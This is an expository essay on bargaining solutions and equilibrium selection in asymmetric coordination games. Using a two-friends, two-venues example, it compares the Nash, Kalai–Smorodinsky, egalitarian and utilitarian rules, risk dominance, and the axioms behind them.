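# Bargaining solutions for asymmetric games and the choice between equilibria

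## Games with several equilibria and unequal players

A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing one outcome from all those that two parties could reach together. In wage talks, for example, an employer and a union both gain from a deal but rank the possible deals differently. The same problem arises in any game with more than one stable outcome if the players disagree about which is best. Equal treatment is hard to argue against when the two players are in identical positions, but when their positions differ, people who all mean to be fair can disagree, and different formal rules can select different outcomes.

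Suppose two friends want to spend an evening together, and each must choose venue B or venue S without hearing from the other. Player 1 prefers B and player 2 prefers S, but each would rather meet at the other's favourite than be alone at either venue. Meeting at B is worth 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, written (2, 1). Meeting at S gives (1, 2), and an evening apart gives (0, 0).

### What the numbers mean

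These numbers are payoffs, which measure how much a player values each outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), the method of deriving them from preferences over lotteries goes back to the founders of game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Player 1's payoffs of 2 for B, 1 for S and 0 for an evening apart mean that she would be as happy with S for certain as with a gamble that gives her an equal chance of B or an evening apart.

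The zero and the unit of a payoff scale are arbitrary. If a function u describes someone's preferences, then au + b describes them just as well for any positive a and any b, as Nash (1950) noted in *The Bargaining Problem*. Changing a changes the unit and changing b moves the zero, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Multiplying player 1's payoffs by ten changes the payoffs for the two meetings to (20, 1) and (10, 2), but the friends' preferences and the game stay the same. We therefore can't conclude from the payoffs that player 1 enjoys B more than player 2 enjoys S. Comparing payoffs between people requires a further assumption, which only some fairness rules need. Money is a partial exception because both players count it in the same unit.

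### Why equilibrium gives no instructions

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Meeting at B is an equilibrium because a friend who switched to S alone would get 0. Meeting at S is an equilibrium for the same reason.

Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, sets out an argument, going back to Nash, for why rational players should care about equilibria. Suppose a theory tells each rational player what to do, the players know the theory, and nobody enforces it. Each player must then find the advice worth following if the other follows it, so the advice must be an equilibrium. The argument assumes that the theory gives a single recommendation for each game, which van Damme points out is doubtful when a game has several equilibria. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression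 of Bayesian Rationality*, found the reasoning circular even for games with one equilibrium, and more perplexing for games with several. Player 1 has reason to go to B if she expects player 2 to go there, and he has reason to go if he expects her to, but neither has a reason to form that expectation in the first place.

Equilibrium selection is the question of which of several equilibria the players will, or should, play. In the symmetric game, studying the payoffs does not answer it, because any argument for one of the two meetings works equally well for the other, as Bhaskar (1997) observed in *Breaking the Symmetry*. He follows John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who required that relabeling the players or strategies leave the selected equilibrium unchanged.

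One equilibrium does pass that test, but it gives both players low payoffs. Each friend randomises independently, going to their preferred venue with probability 2/3. Player 2 therefore goes to B a third of the time, so B is worth 2 × 1/3 to player 1 and S is worth 1 × 2/3. These are equal, so she has no reason to change, and the same holds for player 2. But the friends meet only 4/9 of the time and average 2/3 each, which is less than the 1 that either would get by agreeing to meet at the other's preferred venue.

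Something outside the payoffs may help players settle on an equilibrium. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to focal points, outcomes that stand out to the players for whatever reason. Friends who met at B last time may well go to B again. This can explain how they meet, but it is hardly a reason to think B is the fair choice.

### A fair coin, and why it stops settling the matter

If both friends watch the same coin toss before setting out, and go to B on heads and to S on tails, they always meet, and each has an expected payoff of 1.5. Aumann used this game to show that such a plan needs no enforcement. On heads, each player knows that the other is going to B, so each would lose by going elsewhere. The same is true of S on tails.

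The coin should be fair rather than biased because swapping the two players and renaming the venues leaves the game unchanged. Any reason to give player 1 more would also be a reason to give player 2 more, so the payoffs must be equal, and (1.5, 1.5) is the highest equal pair available. Nash made this idea an assumption of his theory. If swapping the two payoffs in every available pair leaves the set of pairs unchanged, the solution gives both players the same payoff. He took the assumption to express equal bargaining skill.

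Now give player 1 more to gain from B, as in the right-hand column.

| Outcome | Symmetric game | Two-venue game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | (2, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Both choose S | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| They choose differently | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The two-venue game is asymmetric, meaning that swapping the players changes the set of available payoff pairs. Unequal numbers alone do not make a game asymmetric, because Nash counts a set of payoff pairs as symmetric if some choice of units makes it so. For example, the game with meetings worth (20, 1) and (10, 2) is the symmetric game in other units. No choice of units makes the two-venue game symmetric. Player 1 is indifferent between S for certain and a 40% chance of B, with an evening apart otherwise, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. Player 2 is indifferent between B for certain and a 50% chance of S, with otherwise an evening apart. These percentages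 differ whatever zero and unit are chosen for each player's payoffs.

The fair coin still gets the friends to the same place. It gives them (3.5, 1.5) on average, and neither gains by ignoring it. But symmetry no longer singles it out, because a reason to give player 1 more need not also be a reason to give player 2 more. Symmetry also can't decide between the arguments for different coins. One could keep the coin fair to give each venue the same chance, weight it towards S because player 1 gets more than twice as much as player 2 from a fair coin, or weight it towards B because player 1 has more at stake there. One could also object that comparing 3.5 with 1.5 makes no sense when the units are arbitrary.

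### The bargaining problem

To compare such proposals, theorists reduce the situation to a bargaining problem, consisting of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains all payoff pairs the players can reach together, including by tossing a shared coin or taking turns. In the two-venue game it is the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (5, 1) and (2, 2). The Pareto frontier is the part of the set where neither player can gain without the other losing. Here it is the edge from (5, 1) to (2, 2). A coin that lands on B with probability p gives the pair (2 + 3p, 2 − p), so as p rises, player 1 gains 3 for every 1 that player 2 loses.

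Nash assumed that the players can always agree on a lottery between two outcomes, so the feasible set contains the straight line between any two of its points. He accepted that a fair bargain may therefore be a lottery after which only one player has gained anything.

Friends who meet often can take turns instead of tossing a coin. Two evenings at B for every one at S give average payoffs of (4, 4/3), the same as a coin with p = 2/3. The match is exact only if the friends care about the long-run average, because an impatient player also cares who gets the first turn. The friends also need a way to start taking turns. Bhaskar studied players who have no coin and randomise until they happen to meet, and compared a convention of staying where they first met with one of switching. If the symmetric game lasts two evenings and both count equally, his formulas give a 50% chance of meeting on the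 first evening when the players expect to switch, against about 41% when they expect to stay. Players who expect to switch have little reason to hold out for their favourite at the start.

If the friends meet only once and share no signal, they cannot reach the points on the frontier between the two meetings. Randomising in private does not solve this, because independent choices sometimes send them to different venues. *Correlated Equilibrium*, course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes the result for the symmetric game, where an even split looks best but is out of reach, so either someone loses out or the players often miss each other. In the two-venue game, this leaves (5, 1), (2, 2) and a range of worse pairs that include some chance of an evening apart. A rule that recommends a point between the two meetings therefore recommends something the friends cannot do.

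The other half of the bargaining problem, the disagreement point, is the payoff pair that results if the players fail to agree. It could be (0, 0), the payoffs from an evening apart, or it could be each player's maximin payoff, the most that a player can guarantee whatever the other does. Player 1 can guarantee an average of 10/7 (about 1.43) by going to B with probability 2/7 and to S with probability 5/7. Player 2 can guarantee an average of 2/3 by going to B with probability 2/3 and to S with probability 1/3. Many rules measure each player's gain from the disagreement point, so moving it from (0, 0) to (10/7, 2/3) can change the solution.

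The candidate methods for choosing a point are the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the egalitarian solution (equal gains), the utilitarian solution (the greatest total), alternation in equal or unequal turns, and shares based on what each side could threaten. Baumann (2022) notes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that theorists do not usually count the utilitarian solution as a bargaining solution, because it sometimes gives a player less than they could have had without an agreement.

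### Agreements with and without enforcement

Whether the players can hold each other to a chosen point depends on what kind of agreement they can make. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, called a game cooperative if the players can discuss the situation and agree on a joint plan that is assumed to be enforceable. A court or a contract might make the plan enforceable. In a noncooperative game, no outside body enforces agreements, so an agreement holds only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that each player wants to keep it as long as the other does.

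Aumann gives an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which the outcome depends on whether the players can make a binding contract. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. If the players used a fair coin to decide which of them defects while the other cooperates, each would get 3 on average, which is more than they get from mutual cooperation. A binding contract would let them carry out this plan. Without one the plan fails, because the player chosen to cooperate would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

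The friends do not have this problem. Both outcomes in which they meet are equilibria, and Aumann notes that any lottery over equilibria is self-enforcing if both players observe the draw. So once the friends have a shared coin, they can reach every point on their frontier even without a court, and their only difficulty is choosing one.

### Fairness, prediction and aim

Choosing an equilibrium can mean asking which outcome is fair, which outcome self-interested players will reach, or which outcome a player should aim for without knowing the rule the other player follows.

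Fairness is a question for a third party. In *Bargaining games*, Maschler, Solan and Zamir describe a solution as the outcome that an arbitrator or a judge would recommend. Prediction is a separate matter, since players may settle into an equilibrium through habit, a threat or a head start, and it can last even if no judge would have recommended it. Nash's 1950 article does not separate fairness from prediction. It presents the solution as what each bargainer should rationally expect to gain and, on the same page, as the agreements that the two might accept as "fair bargains". An earlier version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, which Nash wrote for RAND in 1950, does separate two methods. One lays down general properties that a solution should have and deduces the outcome from them, and the other models the negotiation itself as a noncooperative game. Even if both methods led to the same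 outcome, a reader could accept the model of the negotiation and still reject its result as unjust.

A player who has to act must decide which equilibrium to aim for. Suppose player 1 has concluded that B is fair, and player 2, using a different and equally defensible rule, has concluded that S is. If each acts on principle in this normative disagreement, they get (0, 0), which is worse for both than either B or S. Baumann lists differing notions of fairness among the challenges for cooperation between artificial agents, and the problem is at least as hard for people.

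Player 1's best choice depends on the probability r that she assigns to player 2 going to B. Her expected payoff is 5r from going to B and 2(1 − r) from going to S, so B is better whenever r exceeds 2/7. Similarly, player 2 should go to S whenever he thinks the chance of finding her there is more than 1/3. A player therefore has reason to follow a fairness rule only to the extent that it bears on what the other will do. If neither player knows the other's rule and each considers B and S equally likely for the other, each maximises expected payoff by choosing their own favourite, so they go to different places.

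## Two friends and two venues: one game, five answers

In the two-venue game, the friends get payoffs of (5, 1) if they meet at B, (2, 2) if they meet at S and (0, 0) if they spend the evening apart. If they choose the venue by flipping a shared coin that lands on B with probability p, their average payoffs are (2 + 3p, 2 − p). Choosing a fair outcome then means choosing p, and five familiar rules give five different values for it.

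### Setting the coin

Let x₁ and x₂ be the players' payoffs from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ their payoffs if they don't agree. Let m₁ and m₂ be the most each could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) defines the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions in these terms. In the answers below, the disagreement point is an evening apart, with payoffs (0, 0).

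| Rule | Requirement | Chance of B | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Maximise x₁ + x₂ | 1 | (5, 1) |
| Nash | Maximise (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) | 2/3 | (4, 1.33) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Make (x₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) equal to (x₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂) on the frontier | 6/11 | (3.64, 1.45) |
| Simple alternation | Spend as many evenings at B as at S | 1/2 | (3.5, 1.5) |
| Egalitarian | Maximise the smaller of x₁ − d₁ and x₂ − d₂ | 0 | (2, 2) |

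The utilitarian total is (2 + 3p) + (2 − p) = 4 + 2p. It rises with p, so the friends should always go to B.

The Nash product is (2 + 3p)(2 − p) = 4 + 4p − 3p², which peaks at p = 2/3. At that point, a slightly higher chance of B raises player 1's gain by the same percentage as it lowers player 2's.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of their largest possible gain, which is 5 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. Setting (2 + 3p)/5 equal to (2 − p)/2 gives p = 6/11, so each player gets 8/11, or about 73%, of their largest possible gain.

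Simple alternation gives each venue half the evenings, regardless of the payoffs. The egalitarian solution selects S because any chance of B would reduce player 2's expected payoff below 2 and leave him with the smaller gain.

Three of these answers coincide if B gives (4, 1) instead of (5, 1). Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study this version in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* and note that a fair coin maximises the Nash product. The fair coin is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They call the game asymmetric because (4, 1) is available and (1, 4) is not. But halving player 1's payoffs turns it into the symmetric game with meetings worth (2, 1) and (1, 2), so a rule that ignores the choice of units has to treat the two players alike. When B is worth 5 to player 1, no choice of units makes the game symmetric, and the three rules give different answers.

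Stastny and colleagues suggest filtering out unreasonable answers by requiring impartiality, which means that it should not matter which player gets which payoff. If the choice is between (15, 10) and (1, 11), impartiality rules out the second, because swapping its payoffs gives (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10). In the two-venue game, however, the filter rules out none of the five answers. Swapping (5, 1) gives (1, 5), which is worse than S for player 1 but better for player 2, so an impartial rule can favour either venue.

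### Equal payoffs and equal gains

So far the disagreement point has been an evening apart. Player 1 could object that she can guarantee herself 10/7 rather than 0, and player 2 can guarantee himself 2/3. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) uses these maximin payoffs as the disagreement point, on the grounds that no rational player would agree to less.

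With (10/7, 2/3) as the disagreement point, player 1 gains 4/7 + 3p and player 2 gains 4/3 − p. These gains are equal at p = 4/21, where each player gains 8/7 and the average payoffs are about (2.57, 1.81). The egalitarian solution is therefore no longer S, even though S still gives the friends equal payoffs. When the disagreement point was (0, 0), equal payoffs were also equal gains. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) uses equal gains, subtracting each player's maximin payoff from their payoff before comparing the players.

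Someone who favours equal gains can argue that the agreement produces only the surplus over what the players could secure alone, so they have only that surplus to share. Someone who favours equal payoffs can reply that player 1's fallback is high only because she values B so much, and that this good luck is no reason to give her more.

Moving the disagreement point also changes two of the other answers, but in the opposite direction. The Nash solution falls from p = 2/3 to p = 4/7, with payoffs of about (3.71, 1.43), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution falls from 6/11 to 28/53, with payoffs of about (3.58, 1.47). The utilitarian solution and simple alternation do not change.

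The directions differ because the rules compare the players' fallbacks in different ways, and so rank them differently. The egalitarian solution compares raw numbers, and player 1's fallback of 10/7 is more than player 2's 2/3. The Nash solution uses the rate at which the frontier lets the players trade payoffs. Player 1 gains 3 for every 1 that player 2 gives up, so player 2's fallback of 2/3 is equivalent to 2 on player 1's scale, which is more than her 10/7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also favours player 2, because his fallback is a third of his best payoff and hers is two sevenths of hers.

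### Changing the units

Multiplying player 2's payoffs by four gives (5, 4) for meeting at B and (2, 8) for meeting at S. The disagreement point is still (0, 0). If payoffs describe only preferences, this just changes the units.

Two of the answers change anyway. The total is now 10 − p, so the utilitarian solution moves from B to S. The egalitarian solution requires 2 + 3p = 8 − 4p, which gives p = 6/7, so it moves from S most of the way to B. The other three answers stay the same. Alternation doesn't depend on the payoffs. The Nash product is four times as large at every p, so it still peaks at 2/3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't change because player 2's gain and his largest possible gain both grow by a factor of four, leaving their ratio the same.

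The utilitarian and egalitarian rules therefore need an exchange rate between the two people's payoffs, which preferences over lotteries do not provide. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes two ways to interpret the payoffs. They may only encode each person's preferences, in which case comparing them across people is meaningless, or they may measure something on a common scale, such as how much money each friend would pay for the evening. Under the second interpretation, multiplying player 2's payoffs by four changes the situation, because he now cares four times as much about the evening.

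It is then less obvious that a fair rule should ignore the change. Rachmilevitch defends ignoring it on the grounds that nobody should take advantage of a partner's low willingness to pay. But the same rule also gives no extra weight to someone who cares a great deal. Whether this is a strength or a weakness depends on whether strong wants should count as claims, a moral question that we can't settle by analysing the game. By contrast, Kalai (1977) proves in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* that, under conditions on bargaining he considers plausible, the bargainers must be comparing their payoffs.

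Agreeing on an exchange rate would not end the dispute either. If the friends accept the original numbers as comparable, the greatest total still favours B and equal gains still favour S. Rachmilevitch also discusses an equal-loss rule, under which both players fall short of their best payoff by the same amount. It gives p = 3/4, which leaves each friend 0.75 below their best.

If player 2's original payoffs are multiplied by three instead of four, the Nash solution gives equal gains and also reaches the greatest total. The total is then 8 at every p, and the gains are equal at p = 2/3, where both players get 4. Rachmilevitch credits Harsanyi with showing that such a rescaling exists in general. The rescaling does not show that the friends actually benefit equally, because the factor of three comes from the slope of the frontier and not from information about how much they enjoy the evening.

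Rachmilevitch also reports that, for two players, the Nash solution is the only rule that ignores units, responds continuously to changes in the feasible set, and always gives each player at least the smaller of what the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions would give them. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails this last test in the two-venue game if we multiply player 2's payoffs by 2.8. Player 1 would then get 5 from the utilitarian solution and about 3.86 from the egalitarian one, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still gives her 3.64, so she could complain that both of the other principles support giving her more. This is some reason to prefer the Nash solution, at least for people who see merit in both of those principles but cannot agree on a scale.

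### Without a coin

If the friends meet only once and share no signal, they have to choose between B and S. Xu and Yoshihara point out that the usual egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky definitions can fail when the feasible set has only a few points. B gives player 1 100% of her largest possible gain and player 2 50% of his, while S gives them 40% and 100%. Neither venue gives them equal fractions, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky definition selects neither. The Nash product still ranks B (5 × 1 = 5) above S (2 × 2 = 4).

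Harsanyi and Selten arrive at the same two products without considering fairness. Their criterion, risk dominance, starts from two players who know that one of two equilibria is the solution but not which one, and it selects the equilibrium that is less risky to play for.

In the two-venue game, player 1 does not know how likely player 2 thinks she is to go to B, so she treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. He would go to B only if he put the chance of finding her there above 2/3, so she gives him a 1/3 chance of going. That is more than the 2/7 she needs for B to be worthwhile, so she goes to B. Player 2 reasons in the same way. She would go to B if she put the chance of finding him there above 2/7, so he gives her a 5/7 chance of going. That is more than the 2/3 he needs, so he goes to B as well.

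This result is better than the one the friends get when each treats B and S as equally likely choices for the other, which sends them to different places. Here, each treats the other's possible beliefs as equally likely and works out the other's choice from that. But both have to start from this same assumption about beliefs, and the payoffs don't force them to.

*A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game* (Kamijo, 2023) describes a shortcut for games with two players and two strategies each, which compares deviation losses. A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is what that player would lose by switching alone. The equilibrium where the product of the two players' losses is larger risk-dominates the other. A friend who switches alone gets 0, so the losses are 5 and 1 at B and 2 and 2 at S. The products are 5 and 4, so B risk-dominates S.

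If one player switches alone, the two spend the evening apart, which is also the disagreement point. A player's loss from deviating therefore equals their gain from the agreement, so the product of the losses is the Nash product, which the Nash solution maximizes. Kamijo recounts Harsanyi and Selten's theorem that this holds in any unanimity bargaining game, where two players divide something and receive their disagreement payoffs unless their proposals match exactly. He extends it to Nash's demand game, where both players also receive what they asked for if their demands leave something over.

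The link can fail when a mismatch is not a breakdown. In a game that van Damme discusses, both players get 4 if they both take a risky action and 2 if they both take a safe one. If their actions differ, the risky player gets 0 and the safe player gets 3. A player who deviates alone loses 1 from (4, 4) and 2 from (2, 2), so risk dominance selects (2, 2), although it is worse for both. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to the better outcome in such cases. That priority does not apply to the two-venue game because neither meeting is better for both friends.

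Van Damme also gives a reason to take risk dominance seriously that does not depend on spreading uncertainty evenly over the other player's beliefs. He and Carlsson studied players who observe the payoffs with a small error. In their example, the safe action pays x if both players take it and x + 1 if only one does. For some values of x, one action is best whatever the other player does. A player who observes a value close to these must consider that the other may have observed one of them. Repeating this reasoning settles the choice for other values too. The players take the risky action when they observe x below 3/2, the value at which the two products of deviation losses are equal, and the safe action when they observe x above it.

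But the margin of 5 to 4 is thin for deciding what the friends should do. If B were worth 3.9 to player 1 instead of 5, the products would be 3.9 and 4, and the friends would have to go to S. At 4.1 they would have to go to B, which halves player 2's payoff. If they could toss a weighted coin, raising B's value to player 1 from 3.9 to 4.1 would move the Nash solution only from about a 47% chance of B to about 52%.

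Suppose we also pick at random each friend's estimate of the chance that the other will go to B, and each friend makes the best choice given that estimate. Both would go to B in 5/21 of cases, both would go to S in 4/21, and each would go to their own favourite in 10/21. Risk dominance identifies the more likely of the two meetings, but the friends are more likely to miss each other than to meet.

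### Randomising, and acting on different rules

The game has one more equilibrium, in which both friends randomise. Player 1 goes to B with probability 2/3, which makes player 2 indifferent between the venues, and player 2 goes to B with probability 2/7, which makes player 1 indifferent. They meet at B with probability 4/21 and at S with probability 5/21, so they miss each other with probability 4/7. Their average payoffs are (10/7, 2/3), the same as each could guarantee regardless of what the other does.

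Neither friend has an obvious reason to aim for this equilibrium. If player 1 goes to B two thirds of the time and player 2 always chooses S, she averages only 2/3. By going to B with probability 2/7 instead, she would average 10/7 whatever he did. The equilibrium probabilities also respond oddly to the payoffs. If B were worth 50 to player 1, she would still go there two thirds of the time, because her probability depends only on player 2's payoffs, while he would go there on average only once in 26 evenings.

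Each fairness rule at least recommends a meeting, but the rules help only if both friends use the same one. If player 1 follows the utilitarian rule and player 2 the egalitarian one, each goes to their own favourite venue and they get (0, 0). If they swap rules, each goes to the other's favourite venue and they still get (0, 0). The failure therefore does not depend on each friend choosing the rule that suits them.

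When the friends share a signal, how much they lose by following different rules depends on how far apart the rules are. Suppose they both watch a wheel numbered from 1 to 33 and agree that low numbers mean B. Player 1 follows the Nash solution and goes to B on any number up to 22. Player 2 follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and goes to B on any number up to 18. They miss each other only when the wheel stops on 19, 20, 21 or 22, about 12% of the time. Even so, their average payoffs are about (3.39, 1.21), and each gets less than if both had followed the same rule, whichever of the two it was. Either player would do better by adopting the other's rule, but if both switch at once, they miss each other on the same four numbers.

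## When one side's options improve: Nash against Kalai and Smorodinsky

In the two-venue game, the friends go to B two thirds of the time under the Nash solution and 6/11 of the time under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The gap is small, but the two rules are based on different ideas about what should happen when the available options change.

Suppose the friends have three venues, worth (0, 1), (1, 0) and (3/4, 3/4). An evening apart is still worth (0, 0), and they can randomize between venues with any probabilities. The game is symmetric, and both rules select the venue worth (3/4, 3/4). Then a new venue opens that is worth (1, 0.7).

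The new venue improves player 2's options. For any payoff above 0 that player 1 gets, the most player 2 can get is now higher. If she gets 0.75, for example, his maximum rises from 0.75 to 0.775. Yet under the Nash solution his payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.70, while hers rises from 0.75 to 1. The frontier now runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7), and the product of the payoffs, x(1 − 0.3x), rises all the way to the new venue, so the friends always go there.

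Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both friends gain. Each friend's best possible payoff is 1 before and after the change, so the rule still requires equal payoffs. The highest equal pair is (10/13, 10/13), or about 0.77 each. The friends reach it by going to the new venue with probability 10/13 and to player 2's favourite otherwise.

Player 2 can complain that an improvement leaves him worse off under the Nash solution. Player 1 can answer that moving from the new venue to the Kalai–Smorodinsky point would lower her payoff by 23% to raise his by 10%.

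### Nash's axioms and proof

Nash derived his solution from four requirements, or axioms. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, presents them in roughly this form:

- Pareto optimality: the solution lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the game is symmetric, both players get the same payoff.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or unit of a player's payoffs does not change the outcome.
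- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the solution is still available, it remains the solution.

Only the Nash solution satisfies all four. The proof works for any bargaining problem, and the two-venue game shows how it goes.

We first choose units in which the Nash point is (1, 1). In the two-venue game that point is (4, 4/3), so we divide player 1's payoffs by 4 and player 2's by 4/3. B becomes (1.25, 0.75) and S becomes (0.5, 1.5).

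Second, no feasible pair in these units adds up to more than 2. If some pair (a, b) did, a lottery that gives (a, b) with a small chance t and (1, 1) otherwise would have a product of about 1 + t(a + b − 2), which is more than 1. That is impossible, because (1, 1) has the highest product of any feasible pair.

Third, in a larger, hypothetical game, the friends can reach every pair of non-negative payoffs that adds up to 2 or less. This game is symmetric, so the symmetry and Pareto optimality axioms select (1, 1).

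The last step is to remove the imaginary options. Since (1, 1) is still available, independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps it as the solution, and scale invariance turns it back into (4, 4/3).

In the original units, the larger game adds an outing worth (8, 0) and another worth (0, 8/3). The argument therefore takes the solution of the asymmetric game from a symmetric game that the friends are not playing. This works only if removing the added outings does not change what the friends should do.

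### Are unchosen options irrelevant?

The usual defence is an analogy with individual choice. Someone who orders fish from a menu that also offers chicken and soup has no reason to switch to chicken on hearing that the soup has run out. Similarly, losing an outing the friends would have passed over anyway seems no reason for them to change their plans.

Xu and Yoshihara offer a second defence, based on solidarity, the principle that one player should not gain while another loses when the options change. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is consistent with this principle because nobody's payoff changes when unused options disappear. But solidarity is also an argument against the Nash solution, under which the new venue raised player 1's payoff by 0.25 and lowered player 2's by 0.05.

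The main objection to Nash's solution is that options the players don't choose can still affect their bargaining power. Suppose two people divide a dollar and each person's payoff is their share. Both rules give them half each. Now suppose a regulation caps player 1's share at 50 cents. The Nash solution is still an even split. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives player 1 a third of the dollar and player 2 two thirds, because player 1's largest possible gain is now half of player 2's.

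Before the cap, an even split gave each player half of their best possible payoff. After it, the same split gives player 1 all of hers, while player 2 still gets half of his. The two rules differ in the two-venue game for the same reason. Removing the imaginary outings cuts player 1's best payoff from 8 to 5 and player 2's from 8/3 to 2. She loses three eighths of her best payoff and he loses a quarter, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution favours him more than the Nash solution does.

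This objection is more convincing as a claim about equal concessions than as a claim about bargaining strength. If player 1 demanded the whole dollar, player 2 would get no more than he would from disagreement, so he would have no reason to accept. It is not obvious why losing the right to make that demand should reduce her share by a third.

### Monotonicity instead

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that keeping Nash's first three axioms and replacing independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity also leads to a single solution. Monotonicity applies when player 1's best possible payoff stays the same and, for every payoff she might get, the most that player 2 can get alongside it stays the same or rises. Player 2 should then not end up with less. The same must hold with the players swapped.

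The proof again uses an imaginary symmetric game, but a smaller one. For simplicity, we assume that players can always throw payoff away.

We choose units in which each player's best payoff is 1. In the two-venue game, B becomes (1, 1/2) and S becomes (2/5, 1), and the highest equal pair is (8/11, 8/11). If the friends could reach only (1, 0), (0, 1), (8/11, 8/11) and the pairs obtainable from these through lotteries or by discarding payoffs, the game would be symmetric, so its solution would be (8/11, 8/11).

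Adding the remaining options leaves each player's best payoff at 1 and makes neither player's options worse, so by monotonicity neither gets less than 8/11. Neither can get more, because (8/11, 8/11) is on the frontier and any increase for one player would push the other below 8/11. In the original units this is about (3.64, 1.45), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

The best reason to want monotonicity is that nobody should have to fear an improvement. If the friends use the Nash solution, player 2 does better by keeping quiet about the new venue. In a lasting partnership, a rule that rewards people for hiding good opportunities does practical as well as moral harm.

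One objection is that the axiom protects player 2 only while player 1's best payoff stays the same. If B's value to player 1 rises from 5 to 10 in the two-venue game, player 2's payoff under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution falls from 1.45 to 1.38, even though his preferences have not changed and the friends have lost no option. If player 2 can legitimately complain about falling from 0.75 to 0.70, it seems he can complain about this too.

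### Full monotonicity and its price

A stronger axiom, full monotonicity, requires that adding options never lower either player's payoff. It conflicts with the three axioms that Nash shares with Kalai and Smorodinsky, as a variation on the three-venue game shows.

Suppose the new venue is worth (3, 0) instead of (1, 0.7). The frontier becomes a straight line from (0, 1) to (3, 0). Dividing player 1's payoffs by 3 makes the game symmetric, so Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance together require the solution (1.5, 0.5). Player 2's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.5 even though the friends have gained an option and lost none. So any rule that satisfies those three axioms violates full monotonicity.

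In 1977, Kalai kept the stronger monotonicity and gave up scale invariance. This leads to the egalitarian solution, which still gives each friend 0.75 when the venue worth (3, 0) opens. Saglam notes that Kalai extended the result to a family of proportional solutions, in which the players' gains keep a fixed ratio, such as two to one in player 1's favor. Under any of these rules, player 2 never loses when player 1's options improve, but the friends need some way of comparing their payoffs to choose the ratio.

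The result also holds for larger groups. In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) proved that when any subset of the players can form a coalition, egalitarian solutions are the only monotonic ones that satisfy some other weak axioms. These solutions give the members of a coalition equal compensation for cooperating, measured in payoffs that are comparable between people.

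Full monotonicity has another drawback in the two-venue game. Suppose S has not opened yet and the friends can meet only at B, for payoffs of (5, 1). Making their gains exactly equal would give (1, 1), so player 1 would have to throw away 4. Xu and Yoshihara's definition of the egalitarian solution allows this, because it rules out only outcomes that both players could improve on. A less wasteful version maximises the smaller gain and lets player 1 keep her 5. But when S opens, the friends go there under that version and her payoff falls to 2, so she loses from an added option, which full monotonicity was supposed to prevent.

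### Risk aversion

Changes in the players' attitudes to risk can also change the set of payoffs. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the EU. Both prefer any deal to disagreement, which gives each a payoff of 0. If the EU's payoff is 1 − t and the country's is t, the Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2.

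Now let the country's payoff be √t, which makes it risk-averse. It would accept a certain tariff of 1/4 in place of an even chance of a tariff of 1 or no deal, because √(1/4) = 1/2, the expected payoff of the gamble. If x is the EU's payoff, the frontier is (x, √(1 − x)). The Nash product x√(1 − x) is highest where its square, x²(1 − x), is highest, at x = 2/3. The tariff therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If both sides are equally risk-averse, with payoffs of √(1 − t) and √t, the tariff returns to 1/2.

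Both sides can get at most 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires x = √(1 − x). Squaring gives x² + x − 1 = 0, so x ≈ 0.618 and the tariff is about 0.382. The country's greater caution lowers its tariff under either rule, but by less under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

Both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give a bargainer less if it is more cautious about risk. This is plausible as a prediction, since a negotiator who fears a breakdown will concede more to avoid one, but it is much harder to accept as a principle of fairness. A poor country may be cautious because a loss would do it serious harm, and an arbitrator who followed either rule would give it less for that reason.

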